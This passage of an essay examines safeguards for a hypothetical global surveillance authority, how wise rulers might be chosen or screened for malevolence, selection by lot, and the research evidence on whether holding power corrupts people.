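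The evidence that surveillance stops rare, catastrophic attacks is much weaker. Cremer and Kemp say in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has been effective at preventing terrorist attacks in the United States. Such attacks are rare, and intelligence agencies keep their successes secret, so the lack of evidence does not prove that surveillance fails. But protests are common and public, which makes them much easier to detect and suppress than a plot by a few people in a private laboratory. A surveillance system could therefore become very useful to an autocrat well before it was reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

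### Limits on the watchers

Several proposals would let a government find dangerous people while learning little about everyone else. In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel uses the example of a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. If the officer opens the bag, he sees everything else in it. A sniffer dog can detect a bomb without revealing the other contents. The search is also easy to check, because the owner can see the dog and hear whether it barks.

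Cryptography can do something similar with data. Suppose an unknown person robs three banks, and the police want to know whose phone was near all three. Traditionally, they would collect tens of thousands of records from the nearby phone masts and look for a match. With a technique called secure multiparty computation, the phone companies' computers can compare encrypted records and reveal only the one or two names on all three lists. Garfinkel believes Estonia has used a related method to find mismatches between companies' tax records without seeing the records.

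These methods restrain a curious or careless official, but they do much less against a ruler, who decides what to search for. A search that can find a phone that was near three robberies can also find the phones that were near three protests. A tyrant would need only a reliable yes or no to "Does this person oppose me?" A narrow physical detector is safer in this respect, because a dog trained to smell explosives cannot find dissidents, while engineers could change what a tag detects with a software update. Searches that never gather the data in one place also leave no archive for a later ruler to inherit.

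Another proposal is to divide control. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which the system runs only if several independent parties give permission, and each decision-maker sees only the information that he or she legitimately needs. A split key shows how mathematics could enforce this. Suppose the key to the recordings is the number 150. Three institutions hold the numbers 412, 873 and 865, which add up to 2,150, and the last three digits of the total are the key. Any two of them can pool their numbers and still know nothing about it, because every possible key remains equally likely until they have the third. (Real keys are far longer, so nobody could try every possibility.)

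Splitting the key gives much less protection if one ruler appoints the heads of all three institutions or can threaten their families. An honest keyholder could protect people already on file by destroying his number, which would make the old recordings unreadable, but the ruler could issue a new key and start recording everyone again the next day. Requiring more keyholders makes it harder for a ruler to control them all, but it also lets any one of them block a search during a genuine emergency.

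Independent audits would make abuse easier to discover. Garfinkel mentioned in his talk that staff at the US National Security Agency had looked up partners and former partners often enough to have a word for it, "LoveInt". Software can keep a reliable log of such searches. Its error rate can also be measured, which is very hard to do for an officer's hunches. Another cryptographic tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets an agency prove that it is still following an approved procedure without publishing details that would help criminals evade it.

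An audit works only while somebody can act on the result. If a ruler has the procedure changed legally, the agency can still prove that it follows the approved rules. If he changes it illegally, the missing proof would alert people. That could matter a great deal while courts, voters or soldiers could still stop him, but afterwards it would only confirm what people already knew.

Two-way transparency would go further by letting the public monitor the people who run the surveillance, for instance through cameras in the monitoring stations and open records of every search. It would help expose petty abuse and might discourage officials from joining a plot. However, a ruler could exempt his own office on security grounds and then extend the exemption. Openness would also do little to protect an unpopular minority if most people approved of how the police treated it.

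These safeguards would make the system harder to abuse secretly, but they would not stop a ruler who controls the police, the courts and the people who write the software. The safeguards therefore depend on other institutions to prevent a ruler from gaining that control.

### Emergency powers without an end

Some critics object to the reasoning behind such schemes, even hypothetical ones, because almost any measure can seem proportionate when the threat is human extinction. Cremer and Kemp describe a "stomp reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by taking emergency powers and then keep them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions came to support a large surveillance network. In response to the nuclear threat, the country gave the president alone the power to launch nuclear attacks and built up secrecy that was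 of doubtful value in stopping the weapons from spreading.

They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, after accounting for the disaster's size and severity. This is weaker support, because governments may use more powers in disasters that are worse in ways the study did not measure. The historical examples show how emergency measures can outlast the emergency.

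In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) explain why this could be worse when the danger is a possible future invention. A threat in the usual sense is direct and looming, like an army at the border, whereas a risk is a set of conditions that might one day lead to harm, so measures against it can spread much further. Citizens can demand their rights back when a war ends, but nobody can announce that the last dangerous invention has been made. They also ask who would speak for "humanity" when deciding what to protect and how, and fear that a global security elite would present its own interests as everyone's.

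Bostrom himself warns in his paper that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, allow an intolerant majority to impose its views, and make people timid because everything they say is on record. Cremer and Kemp do not accept that the scheme is only a thought experiment, because Bostrom published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications and promoted it in a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views. His claims about surveillance are conditional, but an official who wanted to justify it could easily quote his conclusion without the conditions.

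Cremer and Kemp would rather stop dangerous technologies than watch everyone who might use them. They cite a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research in that area. Such bans would still need inspectors, but inspecting laboratories is much less intrusive than inspecting homes. The approach works best when a weapon needs rare equipment, so it is least useful in Bostrom's easy-nukes scenario, where every house contains the ingredients.

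In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković makes two additions to Bostrom's proposals, one of which is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people who want to destroy civilisation, so surveillance that drifts towards totalitarianism could create more of them.

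Ćirković's evidence is mostly fictional, and even in the novel the scientist's main ally is an American billionaire radicalised by ecological ideas. But oppressive surveillance could plausibly create more plotters, and how much this matters depends on how well the surveillance works. If the police stop half of all attacks, a doubling in the number of plotters cancels the benefit, but if they stop 99%, the number would have to rise a hundredfold. The danger is therefore greatest with a partial system that is oppressive enough to make enemies but not effective enough to stop them. Ćirković accepts that something like the panopticon might prove necessary if humanity is unlucky.

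His other proposal is to map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can spot and avoid paths that lead towards a black ball. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car without memorising every part, because he knows how the main groups of parts fit together and which tend to fail. Inventions that nobody has made are much harder to map, and a good map could also guide an attacker. Bostrom notes that research into risks can spread dangerous information.

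Even a partial map could help officials watch a few materials and machines instead of everybody. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people would not need machines of their own. A tyrant would learn very little about his opponents from records of those orders, but the records would protect people only from weapons that require such an order.

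## Can wise rulers be found and recognised?

In the *Republic* (about 375 BCE), Plato compares a city to a ship whose sailors quarrel over the helm. None of them has studied navigation, and they mock the one man aboard who has, because he spends his time looking at the stars. Plato thought that ruling was a skill like navigation or medicine, that very few people could master it, and that a crowd would be no better than the sailors at recognising those few. He proposed to train future rulers from childhood and to let existing rulers choose new ones.

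### Plato's rulers, and his doubts about them

Teachers test whether fear, pleasure or trickery can make the candidates give up the belief that they should do what is best for the city. From about age 20, the successful candidates study mathematics for ten years and philosophical argument for five, then spend fifteen years in junior offices and military commands. The best of them begin taking turns at ruling only at 50.

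Plato also tries to remove the usual rewards of power. His rulers own no land or money, eat at a common table and do not know which children are theirs, so they have no estate to enlarge and no heirs to favour. He thinks a city is governed best when its rulers are least eager to rule. His rulers would rather study than govern, but they accept office as a duty and because the penalty for refusing is to be ruled by someone worse.

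These rules would make it hard for a ruler to get rich, but they do little about pride or fixed ideas. Reluctance is also hard to verify, since ambitious people have a reason to feign it when it qualifies them for office. Because the rulers choose their own successors, nobody outside the group can correct a bad choice. Plato himself expected the system to fail. In his account, the rulers eventually miscalculate the right times for births, inferior children grow up to take office, and the city declines by stages into tyranny.

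Plato went further in the *Laws*, his last dialogue, where he retells a myth in which the god Cronos knew that no human being could have unaccountable control of all human affairs "without becoming filled with pride and injustice". Cronos therefore put nobler, more divine beings in charge of cities. People no longer have such beings to rule them, so Plato wants officials to be servants of the law. He still says that a person with perfect understanding would need no law above them, but he thinks such people hardly exist. A world authority would have something close to the control over all human affairs that he doubts anyone could be trusted with.

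In the *Politics*, Aristotle argues that law should rule because it has no appetites, whereas anger and desire distort the judgment of even the best rulers. He grants that sick people prefer a doctor to a manual, but says that officials differ from doctors. A doctor earns a fee by curing patients and has no reason to do otherwise, while officials often act out of spite or favouritism. He adds that patients who suspected their enemies of bribing the doctor would rather be treated by the book.

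Aristotle concedes that laws are general and cannot cover every case, so officials must judge the rest. He even says that if one person far surpassed everyone else in virtue, the others should obey that person as king. For a world authority, the limits of law matter more than the argument for such a king, because nobody can write detailed rules for weapons that don't exist yet. Its officials would need wide discretion over the matters where a mistake or an abuse could do the most harm.

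### Does it matter who rules?

Karl Popper had Plato in mind, among others, when he rejected the question "Who should rule?" Stabroek News' *How can we minimise misrule?* (2016) summarises his view that the question assumes sole and ultimate power must lie somewhere, and so leaves out the possibility of controlling rulers from the start. In most societies several centres of power compete, and none of them should always get its way.

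Popper (1987), in *On the Theory of Democracy*, argues that it does not matter who rules if people can remove the government without bloodshed, because a government that might lose office has a strong incentive to keep people content. This made him wary of proportional representation, under which a party that loses its majority may stay in power by forming a coalition with a small partner, and voters get used to holding nobody responsible. A world parliament would probably contain many more parties than a national one, so by Popper's reasoning its voters might struggle to vote anyone out.

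Who rules matters even with regular elections. Suppose that each year a good government has a 4% chance of turning bad, and voters have a 25% chance of replacing a bad one with a good one. Over a long period, people would live under bad government about 14% of the time. If better selection cut the 4% to 2%, that share would fall to about 7%. A bad ruler could also start a nuclear war within a single term. And voters can remove rulers peacefully only if those rulers will leave when they lose. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats* raises the awkward case in which rulers who believe in democracy lose power to people who do not.

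Another objection is that somebody must design and run the checks. Belangia, in *Plato contra Popper on 'Who should rule?'*, asks which "we" will tame the government's abuses without being abusive itself, and concludes that Popper has not escaped Plato's question. The objection is partly right, but dismissing a government takes less skill than governing. Aristotle observed that the person who lives in a house can judge it better than the builder, and a diner can judge a meal better than the cook. Different people can also hold different checks, so nobody has to be wise enough to hold all of them.

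Popper's argument is against having a ruler whom nobody can remove, however wise, but it leaves good reasons to look for wise rulers. If people can never remove a bad government, choosing rulers carefully can only delay getting one, not prevent it.

### Do contests for power favour the ruthless?

In "Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that anyone who wants total control needs a large and united following. Such a following is easiest to build from people with few firm convictions, united by hatred of an enemy. Once in power, the regime needs officials to deceive, spy on and intimidate people. Because people with scruples refuse to do this, the regime promotes those who have none.

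Hayek was describing totalitarian movements, and his argument is weaker where officials can refuse an order and keep their careers. But it could apply to a world authority with a large surveillance force. If its officers had to detain many innocent people for every real plotter, the most conscientious might be the first to resign.

Fear could make people worse at choosing rulers. A frightened public is the most likely to accept a world authority, and it may look for toughness rather than restraint. PsyPost's *Major study points to evolved psychology behind support for strongmen* describes an experiment in 25 countries in which people chose a leader from pairs of faces, one of them altered to look more dominant. Of those told to imagine that their country was under threat, 54% chose the dominant face, compared with 42% of those told to imagine peace. The difference is modest, and a dominant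 face is not evidence of bad character.

Psychologists study ruthlessness mainly through four "dark traits", which Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, use to define malevolence:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration.
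- Psychopathy: callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt.
- Sadism: pleasure in other people's pain.

The traits tend to occur together, and everybody has them to some degree. Althaus and Baumann call people "malevolent" only if they have very high levels of at least some of these traits.

People with more dark personality traits may be keener than others to hold power. *Too honest and humble to run for office?* (2025), a five-country study of political ambition, builds on earlier findings that they are more interested in running for office and that honest and humble people are less interested.

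It is less clear whether people with psychopathic tendencies are more successful at becoming leaders. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples and found only a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. The link appeared in men and was largely absent in women. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms say the link is nowhere near as strong as the media suggest.

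Popular claims that psychopaths are four or even twelve times as common among executives as in the general population have no sound basis. The lower figure usually comes from a 2010 study by Babiak, Neumann and Hare, in which only eight of 203 managers (about 4%) met a threshold for psychopathy. Companies had picked those managers for training programmes, so they were not a random sample of executives.

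The best study of who gains power measured personality first and power later, so that having power could not distort the personality results. In *People with disagreeable personalities…*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) tested the personalities of students at three American universities and asked them about their jobs an average of 14 years later. Among 457 people, those who were one standard deviation more disagreeable had on average 0.045 standard deviations more power, which was not distinguishable from zero. Those who were one standard deviation more extraverted had 0.25 standard deviations more power. A second study of 214 people gave similar results. Disagreeable people gained some power by intimidating others but lost about as much by being less generous.

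This is reassuring about ordinary workplaces, but less so about politics. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the dynamics differ there, though he expects that disagreeable politicians would also struggle to keep allies. The result also means that nothing was filtering out disagreeable people, who, as ThinkND's *A More Positive Path to Power* points out, reached the top just as often as nice people did.

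Narcissists seem somewhat more likely to become leaders. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2014), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, found that extraversion can explain this advantage, and that narcissism does not help people lead well. Selectors may be mistaking confidence for ability. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership*, which combines the results of earlier studies, found that how strongly leaders' narcissism was linked to destructive leadership depended partly on how researchers measured narcissism. A panel screening for narcissism would therefore have to choose its questionnaire carefully.

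Even a weak correlation between a dark trait and success in gaining power can matter among the most successful people. If both follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.1, about 1.9% of the most successful 1% would be in the top 1% for the trait, nearly double the proportion in the whole population.

Studies of national leaders are harder to interpret. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) used scholars' ratings of 157 leaders who had competed in 81 elections. The 14 leaders with autocratic tendencies scored higher on dark traits than the others, but the scholars knew how these leaders had behaved in politics and may have disliked them for it. Althaus and Baumann raise the same problem with historical evidence, because biographers look harder for signs of malevolence in rulers who killed millions.

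### Screening for malevolence

Althaus and Baumann think that malevolent rulers such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao contributed to some of history's worst atrocities, and that one who controlled advanced technology could cause permanent harm. They acknowledge that ideology and political instability also mattered, and that much of the evidence linking such leaders to long-term risks is fairly weak. They propose developing tests for malevolence that are hard to cheat, and using them to screen candidates for the most powerful positions.

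Ordinary judgment of leaders' character has a poor record. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and Winston Churchill later acknowledged this mistake but said he didn't think he was wrong about Stalin. Clinical diagnosis doesn't help much either, because psychologists have mostly studied psychopaths in prison, who are often impulsive and violent. A callous person with good self-control may never see a therapist or commit a crime, and Althaus and Baumann consider such people more dangerous.

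Questionnaire answers are easy to fake. In *House of Cards or West Wing?*, Schumacher and Zettler compared 239 candidates for the Danish parliament with ordinary citizens and found that the candidates rated themselves much higher on honesty and humility than the citizens did. The candidates may really be more honest, but dishonest candidates would have given the same answers, so a selection panel could not have relied on the answers.

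The example below shows how much faking can matter. Suppose that 1% of a million people are malevolent, and that 5% of them seek office, compared with 1% of everyone else. A test catches 90% of malevolent applicants who answer honestly and wrongly rejects 10% of applicants who are not malevolent. Then suppose that four in five malevolent applicants can answer just as a decent person would.

| Group | Malevolent | Others | Share malevolent |
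|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1.0% |
| Applicants | 500 | 9,900 | 4.8% |
| Pass the test if nobody fakes | 50 | 8,910 | 0.6% |
| Pass the test if four in five malevolent applicants fake | 370 | 8,910 | 4.0% |

If nobody fakes, the test more than offsets the effect of ambition. With faking, the people who pass are four times as likely to be malevolent as a random member of the public. A second test of the same kind would lower the malevolent share of those who pass only to 3.9%, because people who could fake the first could also fake the second. If an authority chose its rulers at random from those who pass and had 70 successions in a thousand years, its chance of never getting a malevolent ruler would be about 68% without faking and 6% with it.

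A better test would use evidence that the candidate does not control. Charles O'Reilly, a management professor, told Ethical Systems' *Are Jerks More Likely to Have Workplace Power?* that interviews suit narcissists, and that talking to people who have worked with the candidate reveals more. Landay likewise recommends asking subordinates and peers as well as superiors, according to Medical Xpress (2018). Candidates can still charm, bribe or frighten their colleagues, but fooling dozens of them over many years is harder than faking answers on a questionnaire.

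Althaus and Baumann also suggest brain scans that look for pleasure, or a lack of distress, when someone sees others in pain. Researchers would have to develop these scans using known psychopaths, who are mostly those who got caught, so the scans might miss the self-controlled ones they are most needed to detect. Judging people by their brains rather than their actions would also be unfair to anyone who had a dark trait but behaved well.

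Screening also has a political danger, because whoever runs the test gains power over who may rule. A government could label its opponents psychopaths. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* adds that better lie detection might help a totalitarian regime exclude anyone who was not a true believer. A test that nobody could cheat would be especially useful for this, since it would expose secret dissenters. Screening would be safer if independent bodies ran the tests and published their methods, and if failing barred a person only from a few powerful posts.

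Some dangerous candidates would pass a screen for selfishness without lying. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means, including violence. The essay counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 and attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors. These figures depend on debatable classifications, as the essay acknowledges, but they suggest that screening for selfishness would miss many dangerous candidates.

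A fanatic may have no interest in money, work tirelessly and be ready to die for others. Such a person could satisfy Plato's rules about property and duty better than most people, and might sincerely regard ruling as a burden. Asking candidates about their beliefs would identify some fanatics, but it would also give examiners a reason to exclude people whose politics they dislike.

The examiners may not recognise dangerous certainty in themselves either. In a comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a sociologist objected that worldviews can also be deadly when their holders are confident that they are rational and benevolent, citing Western support for the killing of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism was largely to blame, and that liberal democracies have courts, elections and a free press to correct such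 failures. Even if that is right, officials in those democracies did not see themselves as fanatics at the time. The reply also relies on outside correction, which a wise elite with no checks would lack.

### Choosing rulers by lot

Choosing rulers at random removes the advantage that ambitious people have in gaining power, without anyone having to judge character. Athens filled most of its public offices and its Council of 500 by lot. Althaus and Baumann note in a footnote to their essay that officials chosen this way are as likely to be malevolent as the population at large. In the example above, this would lower the chance that each new ruler is malevolent from 4% to 1%, and raise the chance of avoiding a malevolent ruler through 70 successions from 6% to about 49%.

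The lottery has to include everyone, though. A lottery among volunteers would start from the 4.8% in the table, and letting people decline would bring back some of the effect of ambition. But compulsory service would be a serious burden if terms lasted years.

The main drawback of a lottery is that it doesn't select for competence. It is as unlikely to pick an exceptionally wise ruler as an exceptionally cruel one, and the Athenians themselves elected their generals. Inexperienced rulers would also rely on permanent officials, who have usually competed for their posts, so ambitious people could still gain power as staff. And a ruler who was chosen by chance and cannot stand again has no election to fear, and so lacks the incentive that Popper relied on. Athens dealt with this partly by limiting most offices to a year, examining people before they took up their posts and auditing them when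 they left.

Choosing by lot works much better for a large body than for a single ruler. If 1% of people are malevolent, an assembly of 500 would have about five such members, and the chance of a malevolent majority would be practically zero. A persuasive few might still lead the rest, especially in a crisis. A state can also combine methods, as Venice did when it alternated lots and votes to choose its doge.

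The drawbacks of random selection are smallest when the task is to check power rather than to exercise it. A jury does not need to know how to run a police force to decide whether an officer had good reason to search a house. A world authority could leave technical work to experts and let randomly chosen citizens approve searches, investigate officials or decide whether an emergency was over. Ambitious officials would struggle to win over these citizens in advance, because nobody would know who they were until the draw.

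## Does holding power make people worse?

Power might corrupt even a well-chosen ruler. The English historian Lord Acton made the best-known version of this claim in a letter of 5 April 1887: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." The letter, in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, was part of an argument about how historians should judge the dead.

According to First Things' *Power and corruption*, the argument began when Acton wrote a hostile review of a book about the popes by Mandell Creighton, the journal's own editor. Creighton published the review but complained privately, because he thought historians should be slow to condemn people in authority. Acton, who was thinking of the medieval popes who had founded the Inquisition, answered that historians should presume the worst of rulers, and more strongly the more power they held, because no court had been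 able to try them.

The remark was therefore a rule for judging rulers, and Acton offered no measurements to support it. He also thought great men were almost always bad even when they had only influence, and that authority made them worse.

### Three versions of the claim

People who quote Acton may mean that power changes those who hold it, reveals what they were already like, or attracts the corrupt. Each claim implies a different result when researchers assign power at random, and a different remedy.

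| Claim | Expected result of giving power at random | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Power changes people | Most people behave worse than they otherwise would | Short terms and strong checks, whoever rules |
| Power reveals people | Some behave worse and others better, depending on their character | Careful selection |
| Power attracts the corrupt | No change in behaviour | Choosing rulers by lot |

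Power may change people, reveal what they were already like, or attract those inclined to abuse it, and all three claims could be partly true. A corrupt official may have sought the job in order to steal, so studies that assign power at random help separate its effects from the traits of people who seek it. *Interpersonal Power*, a research review by Sturm and Antonakis (2013), suggests that power can profoundly change its holders and also free them to express who they are. The evidence that dark traits help people gain power is weak and mixed, so the kind of people power attracts probably doesn't fully explain why so many rulers behave badly.

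### The main theory

Most psychologists who study power start from the theory in Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). According to the theory, powerful people can get more rewards and fewer people can punish them, so they tend to feel good, look for things to gain, make quick judgments and act on their impulses. People with little power face more threats and constraints, so they watch for danger and hold back. In an earlier working paper, the three psychologists also wrote that people with little power pay more attention to other people's interests.

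This theory implies that power weakens the fear of disapproval that stops many people from doing what they would like to do. It doesn't imply that power makes people cruel, since a ruler who acts on impulse might pardon a prisoner one day and have a critic arrested the next.

### What the experiments did

Adam Galinsky and colleagues tested whether power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), they asked 57 students to write about either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their forehead. Among those who wrote about having power, 33% drew the E so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the other group.

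*Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) used the same kind of writing exercise with 61 Dutch students. Half of them then judged how acceptable it is to overstate travel expenses. The other half rolled dice in a private cubicle and reported a score from 0 to 99, which set how many lottery tickets they received. Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but a group average well above 50 would mean that some had. High-power students in the first group condemned overclaiming more strongly, though the difference fell short of statistical significance, and those in the second reported higher scores.

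In three further experiments, 172 students rated how acceptable it would be to break a speed limit, hide income from the tax office or keep a stolen bicycle. For example, students playing a prime minister who was late for an appointment rated speeding at 7.6 out of 9 for themselves and 6.3 for someone else. Students playing civil servants rated it about the same for themselves as for someone else.

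In the last experiment, students who remembered having power they felt they deserved were again easier on themselves than on others, but those who remembered undeserved power were harder on themselves. If rulers react the same way, a long and demanding selection process like Plato's might do some harm, because it would convince the winners that they had earned their position. The evidence is thin, however, because the experiment split 105 students into eight groups of about 13.

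Diederik Stapel, one of the hypocrisy paper's three authors, fabricated data on a large scale. Levelt (2013), who chaired the investigation, counted 55 fraudulent papers among Stapel's 137 publications and another ten with serious evidence of fraud. Joris Lammers, the hypocrisy paper's lead author, did his PhD under Stapel. He told Ewen Callaway, in *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist*, that he had worked independently and collected all the data in his PhD himself, and the investigators said his dissertation was not under suspicion. Tilburg University labels a different paper by Lammers, Stapel and others, *Power increases infidelity among men and women* (2011), as not fraudulent.

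These statements make it more likely that the hypocrisy data are genuine, but they don't name that paper. The paper also has a small inconsistency. It reports 70 "degrees of freedom", a number that follows from the sample size, for one statistical test. With 42 students in four groups, the number should be 38. Other tests in the same experiment have the right number, so this may just be a copying error.

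In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues gave people real power over money instead of asking them to remember having power. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn. They could help the whole group or take a larger payment that left the group as a whole worse off. In a study of 478 people, leaders were more likely to take the larger payment if they had more followers or more freedom in how to divide the money.

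A second study followed 240 people through repeated decisions. Those who had scored higher on honesty took less at first, but power still corrupted them. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone. These experiments are stronger evidence than the forehead test because the leaders' choices cost other people money. But leaders with more options also have more ways to take money, so some of the difference may reflect opportunity rather than a change in the person.

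Writers on power used to rely heavily on the Stanford prison experiment of 1971. The psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and ended the experiment after six days because guards were abusing prisoners. The experiment no longer counts as good evidence that power makes ordinary people cruel. It had no comparison group, and Thibault Le Texier's *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) shows from archival records that the organisers told the guards how to treat prisoners. The guards who behaved cruelly may have been trying to do what the organisers wanted.

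### Which findings have held up?

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), by Tyler Sabey and colleagues, is the newest large test of the main theory and broadly supports it. The study combined results from 813 samples totalling 269,534 people. Powerful people tended to feel better, pay more attention to rewards and act with less restraint. Power affected behaviour mostly through people's emotions, and it increased boldness more than it reduced caution.

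In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey argues that power, which he compares to caffeine, magnifies whatever was already in a person. He says powerful people are more likely to help others and speak up, but also more likely to take risks, behave aggressively and commit sexual harassment.

Finding both more helping and more aggression among powerful people would fit the claim that power reveals the character people already have, but it would not prove it. Power might instead make the same person more generous on some days and more abusive on others. To tell these apart, researchers need to measure people's character before giving them power. Surveys are also hard to interpret because bold and cheerful people may be better at getting powerful jobs. Anderson and colleagues found that extraverts gained more power, which suggests that this happens.

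Holding a powerful position can also affect people differently from feeling powerful. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, combined 245 samples and found that the feeling predicted behaviour better than the position did. A high position made people bolder by making them feel powerful, but it also directly made them hold back more, likely because most real positions come with duties and superiors. A supreme ruler would feel powerful but have no superiors. Feeling powerful also had stronger effects where people were more accepting of unequal power, as they tend to be at a ruler's court.

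Researchers have not found that power makes people less kind on average. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) examined experiments on helping, donating and cooperating from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants in total, and found no significant overall effect. "State power" here means a temporary feeling of power, not the power of a government.

The result did depend on whether other people could see. When they could, people who felt powerful were more generous than people who felt powerless, by about 0.75 standard deviations. When nobody could see, the powerful were less generous by about 0.37 standard deviations, although the margin of error just includes zero. This suggests that a world ruler who could decide what the public sees might be generous in public for years while behaving much worse in private.

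However, the finding about visible behaviour rests on only ten results from four papers. Two of those papers, one unpublished and one published, list samples with the same sizes and proportions of women, so they may describe the same people. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) also looked at kind acts that don't raise a person's status, and its result suggests that powerful people aren't kind only for show.

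The perspective-taking effect has done badly in replications. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead test in person and ran similar tests online with Americans and Britons. They found an overall odds ratio of 0.85 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 would mean no effect, so their results are consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

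*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated another experiment from Galinsky's paper with 2,969 people. It tested whether feeling powerful makes people more likely to assume that the reader of a message will notice sarcasm that depends on something only the writer knows. The original effect was 0.77 standard deviations, and the new estimate was 0.03, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10. These experiments give little reason to think that a brief feeling of power makes people self-centred, but a long-serving ruler may still lose touch with the public, for instance because officials hide bad news.

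The evidence on power and dishonesty is mixed. Li, Chen and Hildreth (2022), in *Powerlessness Also Corrupts*, found that people with less power told more lies to make themselves look good. Grigorios Lamprinakos and colleagues found that power can raise or lower cheating, depending on what people are thinking when they feel powerful. These results make the dice experiment harder to interpret, because Lammers and colleagues compared powerful students only with powerless ones. Without a neutral group, we can't tell how much of the difference came from power and how much from powerlessness.

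### Evidence from people in office

People hold power in government for longer than they do in an experiment, but researchers can rarely assign it at random. David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson argued in *Hubris syndrome* (2009) that holding power can cause a personality disorder. They list 14 signs of it, including contempt for advice, a belief that only history or God can judge the leader, and a moral certainty that makes the leader ignore costs and practical problems. To qualify for the diagnosis, a leader must show at least three of the signs, including at least one of the five that Owen and Davidson consider unique to the syndrome.

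Owen and Davidson reviewed about a century of US presidents and British prime ministers. They set aside leaders whose behaviour might have come from mental illness, and diagnosed hubris syndrome in David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush. They believe the syndrome usually fades after a leader loses power.

Their method was too weak to establish this. They made the diagnoses themselves from the public record, already knowing which decisions had gone badly, and Owen had been a political opponent of some of the leaders. They had no comparison group of similar politicians who never reached the top. They also defined the syndrome as something that develops in office, so their cases can't show whether power is the cause. The signs may seem to fade after leaders leave office partly because fewer people are watching them. Still, the idea is worth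 testing, and a ruler selected for virtue might well show moral certainty.

Close elections provide a better comparison because luck largely decides who wins them. The loser's later life is therefore a rough guide to what would have happened to the winner without office. In *MPs for Sale?* (2009), Eggers and Hainmueller used this method to study post-war British politicians. Serving in parliament almost doubled Conservative MPs' wealth at death but had no clear financial benefit for Labour MPs.

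Fisman, Schulz and Vig studied Indian politicians in *The Private Returns to Public Office* (2014), using the asset declarations that candidates must publish. Winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster than those of runners-up, including in very close races. The gains went mainly to politicians who became ministers, which suggests that the amount of power mattered.

Both studies measure wealth, not character. Office may make politicians richer without making them worse people, by giving honest ones lucrative contacts and giving those who were always willing to take bribes the chance to do so. In *Effect of Holding Office on the Behavior of Politicians* (2016), Enemark and colleagues came closer to measuring a change in character. They invited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election to play games with money, and found that holding office made people more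 likely to return favours. This could be good or bad, since returning favours can mean keeping a bargain with voters or rewarding someone who paid a bribe.

In all these studies, the losers had sought power too, so the results can't be due to power attracting a certain kind of person. They are good evidence that holding office changes what people do. But members of a legislature answer to voters, courts and party leaders, and few of them have anything like the power of a world ruler.

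### From minutes to decades

Holding power for decades could have much larger effects than those measured in the laboratory. A student in an experiment who writes about a past job as a manager may feel powerful for a few minutes, while still following the experimenter's instructions. A supreme ruler might spend thirty years surrounded by people who depend on his favour. He could replace advisers who disagreed with him, and each unpunished abuse would make the next one seem safer.

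The effects could also shrink with time. People get used to new circumstances, so the good mood that seems to drive much of the boldness might wear off, and experience might teach a ruler to be careful. Some people argue that a completely secure ruler would become kinder, having nothing left to fear. None of the experiments lasted long enough to settle this. Bendahan and colleagues followed leaders through repeated decisions, but for far less time than a reign.

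Even a small effect could matter over many reigns. Suppose the tendency to abuse power follows a bell curve, and only people more than three standard deviations above the average, about 0.13% of people, would cause a catastrophe as rulers. If holding power moves everyone half a standard deviation towards abuse, that share rises to 0.62%. Over 70 successions in a thousand years, the chance of at least one catastrophic ruler would rise from 9% to 35%, although most rulers would seem much the same as before.

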